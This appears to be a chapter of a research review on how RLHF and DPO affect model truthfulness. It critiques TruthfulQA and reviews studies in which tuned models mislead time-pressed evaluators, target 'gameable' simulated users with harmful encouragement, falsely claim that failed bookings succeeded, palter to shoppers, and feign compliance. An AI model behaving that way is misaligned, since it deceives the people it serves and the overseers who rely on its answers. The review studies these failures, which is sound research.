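In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) measured truthfulness at each stage of training for Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first ran SFT on each model with the chosen answers from about 100,000 HH-RLHF pairs. From each SFT model, they then separately ran DPO and reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in RLHF. The reward model for PPO ranked 69% of held-out pairs from the same dataset correctly.

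For TruthfulQA, the prompt listed four or five options and the model had to repeat the correct one. Accuracy fell in every model, by an average of 25% across models and both tuning methods, but the chart's caption describes truthfulness as slightly decreasing, which would be an odd description of a 25-point loss.

The 25% is almost certainly relative to the starting accuracy. Li and colleagues also report a 31% improvement on a test of machine ethics, and they give the error rates behind it: 56.8% before any fine-tuning, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. The average drop is 17.5 points, which is 31% of 56.8. Their 150% increase in stereotypical bias must also be relative, because the scale runs from 0 to 1. A model that started at 40% on TruthfulQA would therefore have lost about 10 points, and one that started at 20% about 5. "Slight" is too mild for a 10-point loss, which is several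 times the sampling error.

SFT caused most of the fall in TruthfulQA performance. This is easy to miss when the fall is attributed to RLHF, because that term often covers the whole sequence from SFT to reinforcement learning. The chosen answers in the preference data contributed to the fall because SFT trained the model to imitate them. Preference tuning itself, which compares chosen answers with rejected ones, had a much smaller effect.

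### The same scores against two baselines

A 2024 preprint of the same work by Li and colleagues has a table of exact accuracies for a different range of Pythia models. Here are the accuracies for three of the five sizes.

| Model | Untuned | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 36.8% | 13.8% | 10.2% | 34.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.9% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 30.5% |

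The PPO model's TruthfulQA accuracy was 13.7 points lower than the untuned 6.9-billion-parameter model's. It was 1.4 points lower than the SFT model's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The SFT stage accounts for the other 12.3 points of the drop.

DPO's effect is harder to judge because its sign depends on the baseline. DPO scored 7.4 points below the untuned model but 4.9 points above the SFT model, and the preprint doesn't make clear which of the two DPO started from. It presents SFT, PPO and DPO as three variants applied to the same models, and mentions the SFT model as an anchor only for PPO. If DPO started from the untuned model, it lowered the score, though by less than SFT did, whereas if it started from the SFT model, it recovered part of what SFT had lost. The published version resolves this by starting PPO and DPO from the same SFT model, and both end up below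 the untuned model.

Some of the scores are probably low because the models did not follow the format. Guessing at random among four or five options gives 20% to 25%, yet the 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 13.8% after SFT. A model that favors misconceptions can score below chance, since the false options state them, but this can hardly explain a score of zero on 817 questions. More likely, the smallest models did not repeat any of the options.

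For the published version, Li and colleagues dropped the smallest models and checked how often the remaining models repeated one of the options before tuning. The rates ranged from 91.8% to 100%. They report no rates for the tuned models. A model that has learned to chat from HH-RLHF might discuss the question without repeating an option, and the test would count this as a loss of truthfulness.

An answer can be hard to score even when it appears to follow the instructions. In the paper's sample prompt, the question is whether more people are alive today or have died in the past. The correct option is that more people have died. The sample answer gives that option's number, followed by the text of a false option.

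The format of the other tests may also have influenced the results. In the bias test, the model has to say whether it agrees with a stereotype, so every "yes" counts against it. In the ethics test, it has to say whether an action is wrong, and every "yes" counts in its favour because the action is wrong in all 983 cases. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would therefore look both more biased and more ethical, which is the pattern in the published results. Li and colleagues attribute the rise in bias to a greater tendency to agree with users, but they read the ethics result as a real improvement. A greater tendency to say yes can't explain every result, because in the preprint DPO made the largest Pythia model agree with more stereotypes but recognise fewer wrong actions.

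The team also tried to trace the changes to individual training examples using influence functions, which estimate how a model's loss on a test item would change if one training example were given more weight. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average contribution of the SFT data to the change in truthfulness was 0.021 for Pythia 6.9B and 0.075 for Llama-7B. Values this low can mean that a few examples account for most of the change. In one pair the team hand-picked as likely to be harmful, the question is about the best-selling candy in the United States, and neither answer names one. Teaching a model to imitate such answers could plausibly make it worse at stating facts, but the team did not retrain a model without the suspect examples, so the attribution remains an estimate.

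### Preference tuning that raised the score

Other training runs had the opposite result. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compares collections of fine-tuning data on Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model than those in Li and colleagues' study. Each version of the model went through SFT on a different collection, then DPO on the same preference pairs. The scores below follow the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that uses MC2.

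| SFT data | Untuned | After SFT | After DPO | DPO against untuned | DPO against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 45.22 | 46.41 | 56.28 | +11.06 | +9.87 |
| SmolTalk | 45.22 | 55.74 | 62.45 | +17.23 | +6.71 |
| TuluTalk | 45.22 | 53.16 | 61.67 | +16.45 | +8.51 |

DPO raised the score by 7 to 10 points, far more than the sampling error. The ranking again depends on the baseline. With Tülu data, SFT and DPO together gained the least, but the DPO stage gained the most, perhaps because SFT had left more room for improvement. SFT helped or did no harm here, whereas SFT on HH-RLHF lowered Pythia 6.9B's score by more than 12 points. The effects of both stages on TruthfulQA therefore vary.

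*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that standard DPO also lowered the MC1 accuracy of a recent model, Qwen2.5-14B, to 47.2%. The paper's own method, F-DPO, which takes into account whether each answer in a pair contains invented facts, reached 58.5%. Adding a round of SFT on factual answers before preference tuning lowered the scores to 45.2% with standard DPO and 56.1% with F-DPO.

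The 11.3-point gap between the two forms of DPO suggests that the content of the preference data matters a great deal. If both answers in a pair contain invented facts, the label can reward only qualities such as style or completeness. Removing such pairs from the F-DPO training data left about 35,000 of 45,000 pairs. F-DPO trained on this smaller set still scored higher on factuality than standard DPO trained on the full set, for all five models compared.

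In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested DPO and related methods on 13 benchmarks, starting from a model with SFT, a model without it, and a model already instruction-tuned by someone else. They conclude that starting from the instruction-tuned model improves truthfulness. This fits with the gains in *Fixing It in Post*, but it is mainly a finding about the choice of starting model. The instruction-tuned model may have been more truthful before preference tuning, in which case preference tuning would explain only part of the result.

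In an early positive result, Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. There were two reasons to expect a gain. Their baseline was again the model before SFT, and Lin, Hilton and Evans had selected just over half of the questions partly because GPT-3 got them wrong, so any sufficiently different model would probably do better on those. Ouyang and colleagues found equally strong results on the remaining questions.

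### Factuality without TruthfulQA

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, also reported results that favour preference tuning, using a different kind of test. They applied PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO to a LLaMA-7B model that had already been through SFT. KTO learns from answers labelled good or bad, without pairing them, and ORPO combines preference tuning with SFT in one loss. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, then judged whether each answer was at least as factual as a reference answer.

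On new prompts from the training dataset, all the methods performed about equally well. On other datasets, DPO and KTO did best, and Janiak and colleagues describe SFT as having the weakest factual generalisation. They measure generalisation as the drop in score from new prompts of the training kind to another dataset. By that measure, however, PPO generalised worse than SFT on AlpacaEval prompts, where PPO lost 17 to 19 points and SFT lost about 14.

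The judge's definition of factuality also differs from TruthfulQA's because it covers completeness as well as accuracy. Models tuned with DPO tended to write long answers, which can gain credit for completeness. Under TruthfulQA's rule for written answers, however, each added claim is another chance to say something false. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 77.6% of factuality verdicts, compared with 98.4% on whether a model had wrongly complied with a harmful request. The 77.6% agreement rate is high enough to detect a large difference between methods, but not to confirm a small one.

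The SFT baseline also differs from the tuned models in its training data. Janiak and colleagues trained the baseline only on general instructions, but added safety data in the preference stage. Differences between SFT and the other methods may therefore come partly from the added data, though this doesn't affect comparisons among PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO.

### Why the signs differ

The clearest cause is the data. HH-RLHF contains answers from early chat models, so SFT on those answers teaches a model to write like those less capable models. The newer collections use answers from stronger models. The labels also matter, because a rater who can't check a claim will often choose the answer that sounds better. The next section discusses this problem.

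The same model can get different results depending on the answer format. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model was told whether something was good, bad or unknown, and then made a claim about it. Cramér's V, which is 0 if the claims are unrelated to the information and 1 if they match it perfectly, fell from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 after it, with a 95% interval of 0.278 to 0.334 for the drop. But the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, used to estimate its beliefs, did not become as confused. After RLHF, the model could still identify the truth but was less likely to report it.

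A multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA could miss this side effect. It could also show a loss that users would not notice, if tuning made a model worse at repeating options but left its written answers unchanged. The version with written answers is more relevant for a chatbot, but most studies avoid it because it requires a judge. Li and colleagues give this reason for their own choice.

Hedging can raise the score under any of the scoring rules. In the written form, a model that learns to say "I'm not sure" makes fewer false statements, so it becomes more truthful but less informative. In the multiple-choice forms, the true answers are often denials or qualified statements, because the questions invite misconceptions. Preference tuning that makes careful phrasing more probable will raise the probability of those answers, whether or not the model is better at telling fact from fiction. If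 the preference data reward confident answers instead, the effect is reversed.

### Steering vectors trained on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has so far served as an off-target test, but it was the target in a Google DeepMind project where Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried to make Gemini 1.5 models more truthful with steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a program adds to a model's internal activations at one layer while the model runs, without changing its weights.

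They trained the vectors with BiDPO, a variant of DPO, on multiple-choice items that each paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Training adjusted each vector so that adding it made the correct answer more likely relative to the incorrect one, and subtracting it did the opposite. Ordinary DPO worked about as well, so the results are informative about preference losses in general.

On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy on new TruthfulQA questions by 16 points. The team compared the vector with two simpler approaches. One put 256 solved questions in the prompt, and the other was LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights. After Google updated the models, the team repeated the comparison.

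| Method | Gain on the first version | Gain on the updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 16 points | 17.6 points |
| 256 solved questions in the prompt | 4 points | 20 points |
| LoRA | 17.8 points | At least 20 points |

The updated model had become much better at learning from examples in its prompt, so the simplest method now did at least as well as the vector, which had not become less effective on this measure. Turner and Kurzeja ended the project and called the result largely negative.

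### New questions from the same benchmark

The team split TruthfulQA into 256 questions for training, 256 for validation and 304 for a final test. The held-out questions were therefore new, so the vector could not have memorised their answers. However, they were written by the same people, in the same format and of the same type as the training questions. If the vector had learned a pattern that works only on TruthfulQA, it would raise accuracy on the held-out questions as much as on the training questions. Small improvements were also hard to detect, because the standard error with 256 questions is 2.7 points at 75% accuracy.

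On the first version of the model, a single training step on one question raised accuracy on the validation questions by more than 10 points. A question about one misconception contains almost no information about the others, so the vector must have changed something general. It may have made the model's answers more sceptical, drawing on knowledge the model already had, or it may have taught the model what correct options in this benchmark tend to look like.

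Tests outside the benchmark can help decide between the two. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise a made-up answer, accuracy initially appeared to rise from 25% to 56% on one part of the data, but the team later discovered that a labelling error had reversed the correct answer to every question. If each question had two possible answers, accuracy actually fell from 75% to 44%. The team concluded that the vectors had at best preserved performance on this test.

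On the first version of Flash, another Gemini model preferred the steered model's written answers to TruthfulQA questions 56.6% of the time. On the updated version, steering made the written answers slightly worse, even though the same kind of training raised multiple-choice accuracy by 17.6 points. The team confirmed the decline in written answers by rating pairs by hand without knowing which answer came from the steered model.

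The multiple-choice gain may still be real, because picking the true option and stating the truth unprompted are different skills, and a vector might improve one without the other. But the team wanted to make the models more factual in general, and the held-out accuracy had suggested far more progress towards that goal than the other tests did. The team later inspected the questions and came to doubt that the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA measures truthfulness at all.

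### Finding the true answer without the question

Turner published the critique, *Gaming TruthfulQA*, under his forum name, TurnTrout (2025). A simple decision tree, which applies a few yes-or-no rules in sequence, could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version using only the answer options, without the questions. He advises against continuing to use that version of the test.

The sample prompt from Li and colleagues' study shows how this is possible. One of its four options is that the dead outnumber the living, and the other three are different wordings of the opposite claim, that the living outnumber the dead. Since only one option can be correct, a reader can rule out the three equivalent ones and choose the fourth without knowing any population history.

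The flaw matters most when the prompt lists the options, as it does for the scores from Li and colleagues and the Gemini project, because the model can then pick out the odd one. A tuned model's score on such a test could rise or fall because it compares options better or worse, even if its beliefs haven't changed. Under the original MC1 rule, the model isn't shown the alternatives and can't compare them, but the rule still rewards it for assigning higher probability to denials and careful wording.

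Two of the benchmark's creators responded with a revision. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) accept that the old format could inflate scores and offer a version with only two options per question, so there is no odd one out. They chose each false option by hand to express the relevant misconception and, where possible, to match the true option in length and format. They say the strongest model in their comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably already close to human performance on the new version, which leaves little room to measure further improvement in models at least that strong.

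Evans and colleagues also report that, among models with similar scores on standard tests of ability, chat models do substantially better on TruthfulQA than models with no fine-tuning. They conclude that post-training makes models considerably more truthful. This evidence is useful because it covers many models rather than one training recipe. But post-training includes SFT, preference tuning and anything else a developer does after the initial training, so the comparison can't show which stage caused the improvement. The questions have also been public since 2021, so developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not.

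The revision left some clues to which answers are true. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit of the two-option version, uses six surface features of an answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, and how long and how varied those words are. A simple statistical model given only these features, again without the question, can tell true answers from false ones better than chance.

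To check a suspicious gain, an evaluator can split the questions by whether the true answer opens with a negation or contains a hedge, and compare the change in score in each group. If preference tuning has made the model more truthful, the score should also rise on questions where the false answer is more cautious than the true one. If it rises only on questions with a cautious true answer, the model is more likely to have changed its style than become more truthful.

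### Factuality tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use TruthfulQA, often to test transfer after training on other data. The 2026 work on F-DPO uses it this way and also measures factuality on AlpacaEval prompts. Janiak and colleagues use a judge model for general instructions and a separate classifier for summaries, which detects claims the original text doesn't support. Evaluators can check a summary against its source document, so they don't need a list of misconceptions.

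Other tests ask for short facts and distinguish a wrong answer from no answer. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. *TruthRL* (2025) takes a similar approach with CRAG, a benchmark that lets the model use up to 50 web pages per question. Its truthfulness score gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of uncertainty and −1 for a false answer. The paper's DPO baseline builds preference pairs differently for questions the model can answer and questions beyond its knowledge.

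Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and preference tuning then teaches it to decline when it is unsure:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 40 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 |
| False | 50 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 40% |
| Truthful under TruthfulQA's rule for written answers | 50% | 80% |
| Informative, counting every answer that isn't declined | 100% | 60% |
| *TruthRL* score per question | 0.0 | 0.2 |

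After tuning, the model gave 10 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer false ones. This looks like harm if judged by accuracy alone, and like a very large improvement if judged by TruthfulQA's written rule alone. Whether it is a good exchange depends on how the model will be used, because a false answer about a drug dose does far more harm than one in a pub quiz. If a study publishes all three counts before and after each training stage, readers can decide for themselves how much each count matters.

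## Training on approval: ratings rise and correctness does not

People who label preference data rarely have the correct answer to compare against. They judge by what they can check in the time available, so training on their labels rewards any answer that passes the check, including wrong ones. Ratings alone can't show how often this happens. Three experiments from 2024 and 2025 therefore compared ratings with the correct answer, the harm done to particular users, or the model's own estimate of what is true.

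### Judging a long story in three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers that models wrote before and after RLHF, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model had to pick one of two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. Evaluators could see the story and the question, and had three minutes to judge the answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's own tests, which averaged 34 per program.

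The team hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. A trial round had removed careless evaluators and readers who simply agreed with the model. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had written an answer. The "before" models had already been through SFT, so the differences come from reinforcement learning.

For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two chatbots. There was no such dataset for programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. The evaluators' verdicts correlated more closely with this reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49).

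| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness hardly improved in any of the three runs. The last column gives the false acceptance rate, which the team calculated only on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

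Approval is a poor guide because it mixes several quantities. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that evaluators accept, and $f$ the false acceptance rate. Approval $A$ and the evaluators' error rate $E$ are then

$$A = ct + (1-c)f, \qquad E = c(1-t) + (1-c)f.$$

Approval rises if the model is right more often, but also if evaluators accept more wrong answers. Subtracting the error-rate equation from the approval equation gives $A - E = c(2t-1)$, which does not contain $f$. In the first row of the table, approval rose by 6.0 points and the error rate by 15.6. If about half of the answers were correct both before and after, $t$ must have fallen by almost 10 points, meaning that evaluators accepted more wrong answers and also rejected more right ones. Their overall error rate rose to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

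The evaluators worked as hard as before, but the answers had changed. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before RLHF, the reading model often supported a wrong choice with irrelevant quotations, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards it stuck to one answer and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The tuned programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first. In one example, the tuned model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of them, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

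### The time limit, the reward and the missing story

Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so we don't know how many of these errors evaluators would have caught in an hour. But in an additional experiment on 160 of the 250 questions per task, they changed the reward and trained the models to be correct. Correctness went up, approval rose slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased much less than it had under the original reward, although evaluators were under the same time pressure. This suggests that while a short deadline makes people easier to fool, models learn to fool them only when the reward is flawed.

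Researchers disagree about how flawed the reward was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique published after that paper appeared at a conference in 2025. They found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens before the model received it. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward models didn't receive the story at all. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model can't be used to detect its errors. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

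They then gave the full story to both the model and the Chatbot Arena reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they withheld the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing story therefore explains most of the failure to improve, but the cause of the slight fall in the original run is less clear.

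The critique of the programming task is milder. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input and lost their endings. The model's 384-token output limit may also have encouraged dense code, which would account for some of the loss of readability. Chandna and colleagues still write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on programmers.

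*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply by the original team. They say that popular training software often truncates inputs. They also defend withholding the story from the reward model, because people with limited time can't check a long source for every answer. That is true of much preference labelling, but the evaluators in this study had the story, if only for three minutes. The original paper also didn't discuss withholding the story as a design choice.

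The critique weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces this effect by default. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the two reward models used for the reading task. A model that is right 72% of the time may still have become more convincing when it is wrong. Measuring accuracy and approval can't show whether that happened, so someone would have to measure false acceptance again with the repaired models.

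Such a measurement needs questions with known answers and evaluators who don't know them. It is feasible for reading tests and short programs, but not for a market forecast or a legal opinion on a new statute, because no answer key exists when people rate the answers. Sometimes an answer could be checked but nobody checks it, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes invented references as such a case. Raters have to look up the sources to tell whether an answer that looks well sourced really is, and preference pipelines skip this step because it is expensive.

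Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. The technique had scored 99.3% (guessing scores 50%) on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. The RLHF model may still have had some internal sign of the error because, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out, a probe that fails on a new task may just not transfer to it.

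### Learning which users to manipulate

Paid evaluators are strangers to the model, so it can only learn tricks that work on most of them. Users reveal much more about themselves, and many chat services collect their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model is trained on such ratings. (Micah Carroll is also an author of the critique of Wen and colleagues' experiment.)

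The users were simulated, in most settings by a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that rated another copy's replies from 1 to 10. The team labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, tuned the model on them, and repeated this with new conversations. For the tuning they used KTO, which doesn't require preference pairs. They set up four kinds of conversation in which a harmful reply could earn a good rating.

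| Conversation | What earned a high rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | No mention of the failure | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice about a risky action | The user tries the action and enjoys it | Leave out the drawbacks |
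| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The starting model had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, yet the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and the others gave high ratings to sound advice. Notes in the prompt described each gameable user as easily led and each of the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

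A simple calculation explains why such a small group is enough. Suppose that harmful encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by $a$ and lowers another user's rating by $b$, and that the model's information about a user implies a probability $g$ that the user is gameable. Encouragement pays if

$$g\,a > (1-g)\,b.$$

Without any information about the user, $g$ is 0.02, and encouragement increases expected reward only if $a$ is more than 49 times $b$. If the notes reliably identify gameable users, $g$ is close to 1 for those users and close to 0 for everyone else, however rare gameable users are. A smaller group provides fewer examples to learn from but doesn't remove the incentive to encourage them.

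In another version, the notes didn't mention gullibility. Half of the users were gameable, and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the original notes, perhaps because describing someone as gullible had made it more careful. When the opening messages gave no clue, the model had to learn about users from the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

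### What an average over users conceals

Developers often evaluate a chatbot by one figure, such as the share of all conversations that contain harmful advice. That figure can improve while a small group is much worse off, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Conversations with harmful advice | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3% | 3% | 3.0% |
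| After training | 80% | 1% | 2.6% |

If the figure for advice to other users had stayed at 3%, the overall figure would have risen to 4.5%. With 400 conversations from before training and 400 from after, a rise of 1.5 percentage points is barely more than one standard error, so a developer would probably dismiss it as noise. A random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of containing no gameable users.

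More conversations would solve the sampling problem, but only if they came from the same population of users, and the prompts in public benchmarks don't. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. One sycophancy test adds a remark such as "I think the answer is..." to a quiz question to see whether the model changes its answer, and the other checks whether the model praises a piece of work more when users say they like it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences. Training often had no effect on the scores even when every user was gameable. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the scores were no different from those of the starting model.

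These tests missed the problem because quiz questions and unfinished sentences contain none of the cues that set off the behaviour. The behaviour did spread beyond the exact training prompts, to new topics of the same kind and sometimes to other settings. For instance, the model trained to give advice on risky actions also lied about failed bookings.

Reporting results separately for each group would reveal the harm, provided that someone knows what the groups are. Williams and colleagues knew because they had created the groups. A company with real users may not know who is easily influenced, and the favourite-colour experiment shows that the model may rely on a trait nobody would think to check. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious replies to the kinds of prompts used in training. Usually only the developer can do this, because outside evaluators have no access to the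 training conversations.

Reading the model's reasoning is another possible check. When the team asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to think in a private scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice to gameable users as good for them. In some notes, it openly described a plan to manipulate. However, the instructions pushed the model very hard to explain its motives, and written reasoning does not always reflect how a model arrives at an answer.

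### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm during training by mixing in examples from two public safety datasets, one of them HH-RLHF, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats, but it improved the benchmark scores. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

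Filtering was more effective but unreliable. GPT-4o-mini screened the conversations and removed any it classified as harmful before the model trained on them. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but began to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter let many of these conversations through, even though its instructions specified that users couldn't see the error messages. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

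These results depend on simulated users, and some of the settings are contrived. The booking tool always fails, and simulated users who try a risky action always enjoy it. The experiment can't measure how many real users would reward manipulation or how quickly a deployed model would find them. It tested whether training on ratings can produce targeted harm, and the 2% result weakens the objection that most people are sensible. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, the subject of the next section, is a deployed case in which user ratings misled a developer. Repeating the experiment with real users would expose vulnerable people to harmful advice, so simulation may remain the only acceptable way to run it.

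### Claims that no longer follow the model's own estimates

*Machine Bullshit* examines whether a model trained on user satisfaction still reports what it takes to be true. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth, unlike lying, in which the speaker keeps track of the truth in order to conceal it.

Their Bullshit Index compares two quantities for each statement. One is $p$, the probability that the model gives to the statement being true when it answers a multiple-choice question. The other is $y$, which is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false. The index is

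$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average values of $p$ for the statements that the model claims are true and false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of $p$, and $q$ is the share of statements that it claims are true. The fraction $r$ is an ordinary correlation between $p$ and $y$.

Suppose a model gives four product claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it tells the user that the first two are true and the last two false, $r$ is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it also presents the third claim as true, $r$ falls to 0.65 and the index rises to 0.35. A model that always claims the opposite of what it considers true also scores near 0, so readers need the sign of $r$ to distinguish honesty from consistent lying. If a model says that all four claims are true, $q$ is always 1 and the correlation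 is undefined, although shoppers should worry about this behaviour most.

The main experiment used a simulated shop, with tuned models and scenarios from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. A customer looks for a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices, while the assistant has more information. The researchers varied whether that information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it did not, or left this unclear. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

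| The assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not known | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The paper concludes that RLHF increases deception more when the truth is unknown than when it is known to be unfavourable. This is correct in percentage points (increases of 63.6 and 56.1 respectively) and in the odds the paper tests, but not as a ratio. False claims about absent features became 5.8 times as common, while unfounded claims about unknown features became 4.0 times as common.

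On the original shopping scenarios, the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of responses receiving the top rating of 5 after RLHF. The paper calls this a 48% increase but doesn't make clear whether it means percentage points. The rating reflected the customer's immediate impression, so a cheerful false claim could receive a 5. *RLHS* proposes collecting ratings after simulating what happens next, when the customer would know whether the product has the feature.

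The researchers also used a language model to detect four kinds of misleading language. One was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In the shop, paltering increased by 57.8% and unsupported claims by 55.6%. The increases were 7.9% and 9.4% on general advice outside the shop, and about 4% each on political questions, so the change was mostly specific to the kind of conversation used in training. Paltering was also associated with worse purchases after RLHF than before, and its estimated harm to the customer rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale.

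These labels are weaker evidence than the table of claims, for which the researchers controlled what information the assistant had and a judge only had to identify what it claimed. Human annotators' agreement on what counted as misleading was only 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases, but this is weaker support for its labels because the annotators agreed so little.

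Unlike the false acceptance rate, the Bullshit Index doesn't require an answer key, because it compares a model's claims with the model's own estimates. It can therefore be used on questions nobody has settled, but it doesn't detect false claims that match those estimates, so a badly misinformed model can have a low index. Calculating the index requires the probabilities of the model's answers, which someone with access only to the text could at best approximate by asking the same question many times. The index also assumes that a multiple-choice answer reflects what the model takes to be true. If tuning changes how the model answers such questions, the index may change for that reason alone.

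Preference tuning that doesn't reward satisfaction in this way need not make models more deceptive. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examined a different form of dishonesty, in which a model pretends to comply with a harmful request but gives a deliberately useless answer. Among publicly released SFT and DPO models from two families, the SFT models did this slightly more often, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.44$). The paper reports comparing six models. With so few, an exact two-sided version of its test could not produce a $p$-value below 0.1 even if every DPO model had been more dishonest than every SFT model. The result is therefore weak evidence that DPO has no effect.

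## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Experiments with simulated users can show that training on ratings sometimes produces harmful behaviour, but they can't show whether a company's normal release process would catch it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it less than a week later because it had made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI published an explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April and a much more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

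The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

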